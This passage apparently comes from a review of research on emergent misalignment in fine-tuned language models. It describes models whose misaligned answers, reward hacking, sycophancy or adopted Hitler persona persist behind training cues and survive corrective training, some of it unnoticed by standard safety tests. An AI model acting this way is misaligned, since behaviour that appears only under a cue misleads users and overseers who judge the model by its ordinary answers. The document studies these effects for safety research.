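A second experiment mixed insecure code with good answers to ordinary users. This time the cue was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer inside Python code.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the cue, in any mixture up to 90% insecure code | With the cue, 20% insecure code | With the cue, 90% insecure code |
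|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% hardly changed how often the model gave misaligned answers when the cue was present. On some questions, it gave more misaligned answers with a smaller share of insecure code. The good data made the model behave well in ordinary conversation but did little to change its behaviour in a coding context. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, both with insecure code and with bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

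### Good examples afterwards

Developers often find a problem only after training, so Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on good conversations. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding cue, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

The good examples probably removed well over nine tenths of the bad behaviour, even though they were conversations and the cue came from coding. With the same cue, the mixture containing 90% insecure code had produced 25.0% bad answers, against 0.41% here. The little that survived did not show up on the standard questions and is too small to measure precisely. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten bad answers, compared with about one without the cue, and most of the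 ten came from two questions.

More misalignment survived in other models. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions after its 10,000 good examples, but Dubiński and colleagues describe its misalignment under the coding cue as substantial. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the cue persisted after about 43,000 good examples. They also summarise a 2025 Anthropic study, led by Monte MacDiarmid, of models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on conversations removed the misalignment from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. The training in the Anthropic study was much closer to what developers do than the GPT-4o experiments were, so it would be unwise to treat 0.41% as typical.

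A quick correction can also be misleading simply because the safe and risky answers differ in length. In the experiments by Rao and colleagues, the safe answers were much longer. They saw similar trends with medical data. The safe examples may have taught the model to write long answers before they taught it to give good advice. If the model had associated bad advice with short answers, it could then look corrected. Rao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would make answer length one more cue.

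### Which contexts the data cover

Training on narrow harmful data makes some models bad in general and others bad only when a cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by shifting the model's behaviour everywhere and by teaching it additional behaviour tied to features of the training prompts. A small calculation shows how the choice of data could determine the balance between the two.

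Let c be a model's tendency to misbehave in any context, and g its extra tendency to misbehave when a cue is present. The model's misbehaviour is c without the cue and c + g with it. Both c and g start at 0. The target is 1 for bad examples and 0 for good ones, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Training data | c | g | Misbehaviour without the cue | Misbehaviour with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
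| Bad examples with the cue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bad examples with the cue, mixed with good ones without it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad examples with the cue, then good ones without it | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad examples with the cue, then good ones with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the training examples show misbehaviour and contain the cue, each one raises c, which acts on every prompt, and g, which acts only when the cue is present, by the same amount. Half of the misbehaviour then spreads to prompts without the cue, which is ordinary emergent misalignment. Mixing in good examples without the cue forces c back to 0, and g has to grow to compensate. If those good examples come afterwards instead, they remove c but leave g unchanged, because they give it no gradient. The misbehaviour behind the cue is then weaker than after mixed training, as it was in GPT-4o, but it remains. Only good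 examples that contain the cue remove both c and g.

GPT-4o lost far more than half of its misbehaviour under the cue, presumably because its general and cue-bound tendencies share weights, whereas c and g do not.

The same reasoning explains why Soligo and colleagues' KL penalty kept misalignment within medicine, since the penalty added other subjects to the loss. The small calculation does not predict that their narrow models would become broad again without the penalty, because a model with c = 0 and g = 1 already fits the bad examples perfectly, so further training would not change it. The real narrow models fit slightly less well than the broad ones, so training could still improve their fit by making them broader.

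Coverage also depends on whether the model can easily tell the contexts apart. In Soligo and colleagues' experiment, good advice on other subjects did not prevent broad misalignment when a sixth of the training data was bad medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues' models showed almost no misalignment in ordinary conversation even when 90% of their training data was insecure code. Code looks nothing like conversation, whereas bad medical advice looks a lot like good advice on another subject. That can't be the whole explanation, since poisonous and safe recipes also look alike and GPT-4o still distinguished them. The models also differed in size and in how many of their weights the researchers trained, and either difference might matter.

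Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested the importance of coverage more directly, using training data that contained nothing bad. In one experiment, they fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples of good advice about keeping and sharing data, such as preserving research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models about data that should stay private, such as the records of a mobile app's users. The models gave misaligned answers to at most 2.4% of these questions before fine-tuning, and to between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards, depending on the model.

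Adding examples of safe behaviour from a general collection did not reliably help, even when the researchers used 4,000 of them, four times the amount of the original training data. But about 50 good answers from the relevant context, questions about private data, brought the rate back to where it had started.

One possible reason is that, before fine-tuning, questions about research data and questions about users' data produced very similar activity inside the models. Fine-tuning then shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers made the two kinds of question less similar inside the network during training, the models gave fewer misaligned answers in most settings, though they learned the training data slightly less well. The general safety examples may have been too different from the privacy questions to change the models' answers to them much.

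A developer who knows which context is affected can therefore correct it easily. Finding that context is much harder, because the training data contained no bad examples that would reveal it and scores on general safety tests barely changed.

### Cues from the training prompt

Developers sometimes try to prevent emergent misalignment with an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction added during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested. If the instructions already call a model malicious, training it to write insecure code puts less pressure on it to become malicious in general. The developer removes the instruction before release. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

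Inoculation attaches a cue to every bad example. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on data that taught GPT-4.1 to take on the character of Adolf Hitler when a question had a certain format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and in most training runs this nearly eliminated the behaviour once the prompt was removed. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate rose to almost 100%.

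The cue was also much broader than the prompt. A request to be funny when roleplaying brought back the Hitler persona in some of the models, and so did an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, which mentioned well-known people of the twentieth century, only close paraphrases worked as cues. Nobody yet seems able to predict how broad a cue a given prompt will create.

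Ordinary text can also become a cue by accident. In one small replication, a hobbyist fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Dubiński and colleagues' 10,000 good conversations. The model's software had silently added a standard sentence about its name and maker to every example. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time with that sentence and 2% without it, while the original model gave none either way. Some of the supposedly good conversations contained poor replies, which might have caused the misalignment. The effect is small and depends largely on questions the hobbyist wrote.

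### Training a model to agree with itself

If a model's values depend on cues, it seems natural to train it to behave the same way with and without those cues. *Consistency training* does roughly this by using the model's own outputs as training data and rewarding agreement between them, for example across several attempts at a question or several phrasings of it.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency training methods to models they had deliberately given a fault. The training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to earn rewards) in 63%, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25% and usually made it worse.

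One method paired a plain prompt with one that had added text that tended to bring out the unwanted behavior, and trained the model so that its internal activity on the second prompt matched its activity on the first. On average, this cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17, but raised sycophancy by 19.

In the calculation with c and g, matching the two prompts would remove g and leave c alone. This works well if the model behaves well without the cue. But a model that starts with c = 0.5 and g = 0.5 would end up misbehaving by 0.5 in both contexts, so its values would be more unified but still not good. Africa and Mani point out that their sycophantic models were often sycophantic on the plain prompts too, so the training had bad behaviour to copy.

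They also suggest that consistency strengthens stable behaviours and weakens unstable ones. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed one pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. Answers from a small model and a large one diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

This is plausible, but most of the improvement occurred even without choosing the most consistent answers. Training a model on one of its own answers per question, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by 7 points and left sycophancy about the same. Selection seems mainly to have made sycophancy worse, and that effect was strong only in models with little earlier training as assistants. In Llama models that had already been through such training, sycophancy hardly changed on average.

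The word "entrench" in the title therefore fits sycophancy much better than the other faults. Africa and Mani did not try their methods on a model whose misalignment appeared only when a cue was present. Pairs of prompts might work well on such a model if the developer knew the cue.

### Why reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour

Erosion also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They ran reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers many times each, then compared the best results of each method. Reinforcement learning improved the model at a new task while leaving its scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning on examples reached similar scores on the new task only by lowering scores on the unrelated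 tests.

The explanation starts from the fact that most tasks have many good answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, one right answer with probability 0.3, and another right answer, worded differently, with probability 0.1. Reinforcement learning samples from what the model already says and strengthens whatever is right. If it does this without otherwise favouring either right answer, they keep their ratio of three to one and end up at 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the original model is:

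0.75 × ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

No other set of probabilities that avoids the wrong answer is closer to the original by this measure. Suppose a developer instead fine-tunes the model on examples that all use the second wording. That wording's probability rises to 1, and the KL divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but fine-tuning moves it much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning ends at the closest fully correct solution the model can represent.

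They tested the idea on a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit, so the network could be right in many ways. Across both training methods, the KL divergence on this new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot how to classify pictures of clothes, while the total size of the weight changes accounted for 34%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

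The researchers also calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers and fine-tuned on those. The network then forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model preserved the old abilities, and reinforcement learning is one way of doing that.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes significantly less forgetting, across several tasks and kinds of model. It attributes this to training on the model's own outputs, which lets the model settle on one good kind of answer instead of covering every kind in someone else's data.

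Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, dispute the importance of training a model on its own outputs. They trained small models to imitate larger ones on text written by either the small model or the larger one, and kept everything else the same. The source of the text had little effect on forgetting, but the learning rate had a large effect. At the lower of two rates, average scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, while at a rate five times higher they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

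These findings may be compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation relies on a model being free to choose the nearest of many good answers, and a small model that imitates a larger one has little of that freedom because it has to match particular probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried several learning rates for both methods. Still, comparing a gentle run of reinforcement learning with an aggressive run of fine-tuning will show less forgetting in the first, whatever the reason.

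These experiments tested things like general knowledge, following instructions, truthfulness and programming, but not values. If values behave similarly, reinforcement learning on a new task should leave most old values in place, whether harmful or good. A developer probably couldn't rely on later reinforcement learning in coding to remove a bad habit in conversation.

Reinforcement learning might also create fewer cue-bound values in the first place. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the false answers, 21.6% of the trained model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned under that prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and variants of the prompt no longer had any effect. However, fine-tuning on a model's own outputs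 only approximates reinforcement learning, and it helped one other model much less.

### When long training replaces a mechanism

Training can sometimes completely remove a strategy that a network learned earlier, even when no examples were chosen for that purpose. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) observed this in a two-layer transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. The network was given two handwritten characters, each with a label, and had to label a third that was the same kind as one of them. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training.

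The network could solve this by finding the matching character on display and copying its label. It could also memorize which label went with each of 12,800 kinds of character and pick that label from the two shown. Both strategies gave the same answer in training. To see which the network used, the researchers swapped the two labels. A network that copied would give the label now paired with the matching character, and one that had memorized the labels would give the original.

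The network first learned to copy. Memory then grew stronger, and the two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training examples. By the end the network relied on memory and could no longer copy. At 32 examples per step, the changeover took roughly 500,000 steps. Dubiński and colleagues trained on 10,000 good conversations at four per step, which took 2,500 steps. The networks and learning rates are far too different for an exact comparison, but a short round of corrective training may end before this kind of replacement gets very far.

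The two strategies also shared the second layer, which both used to carry a label forward to the output. The switch from copying to memory happened almost entirely in the first layer. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved much as before, except at the very start of training. Copying could not develop quickly on its own, and it appeared when it did because the slower strategy was already helping to form the second layer. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

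Two behaviors can thus depend on the same weights and still compete, with one eventually displacing the other. Copying and remembering are skills rather than values, and this network is tiny, so a harmful value in a large model may not disappear on the same schedule. The outcome also depended on the data. The matching example was usually a different drawing of the character the network had to label. When the researchers used the same drawing for both, remembering no longer had a long-run advantage, and the network kept copying.
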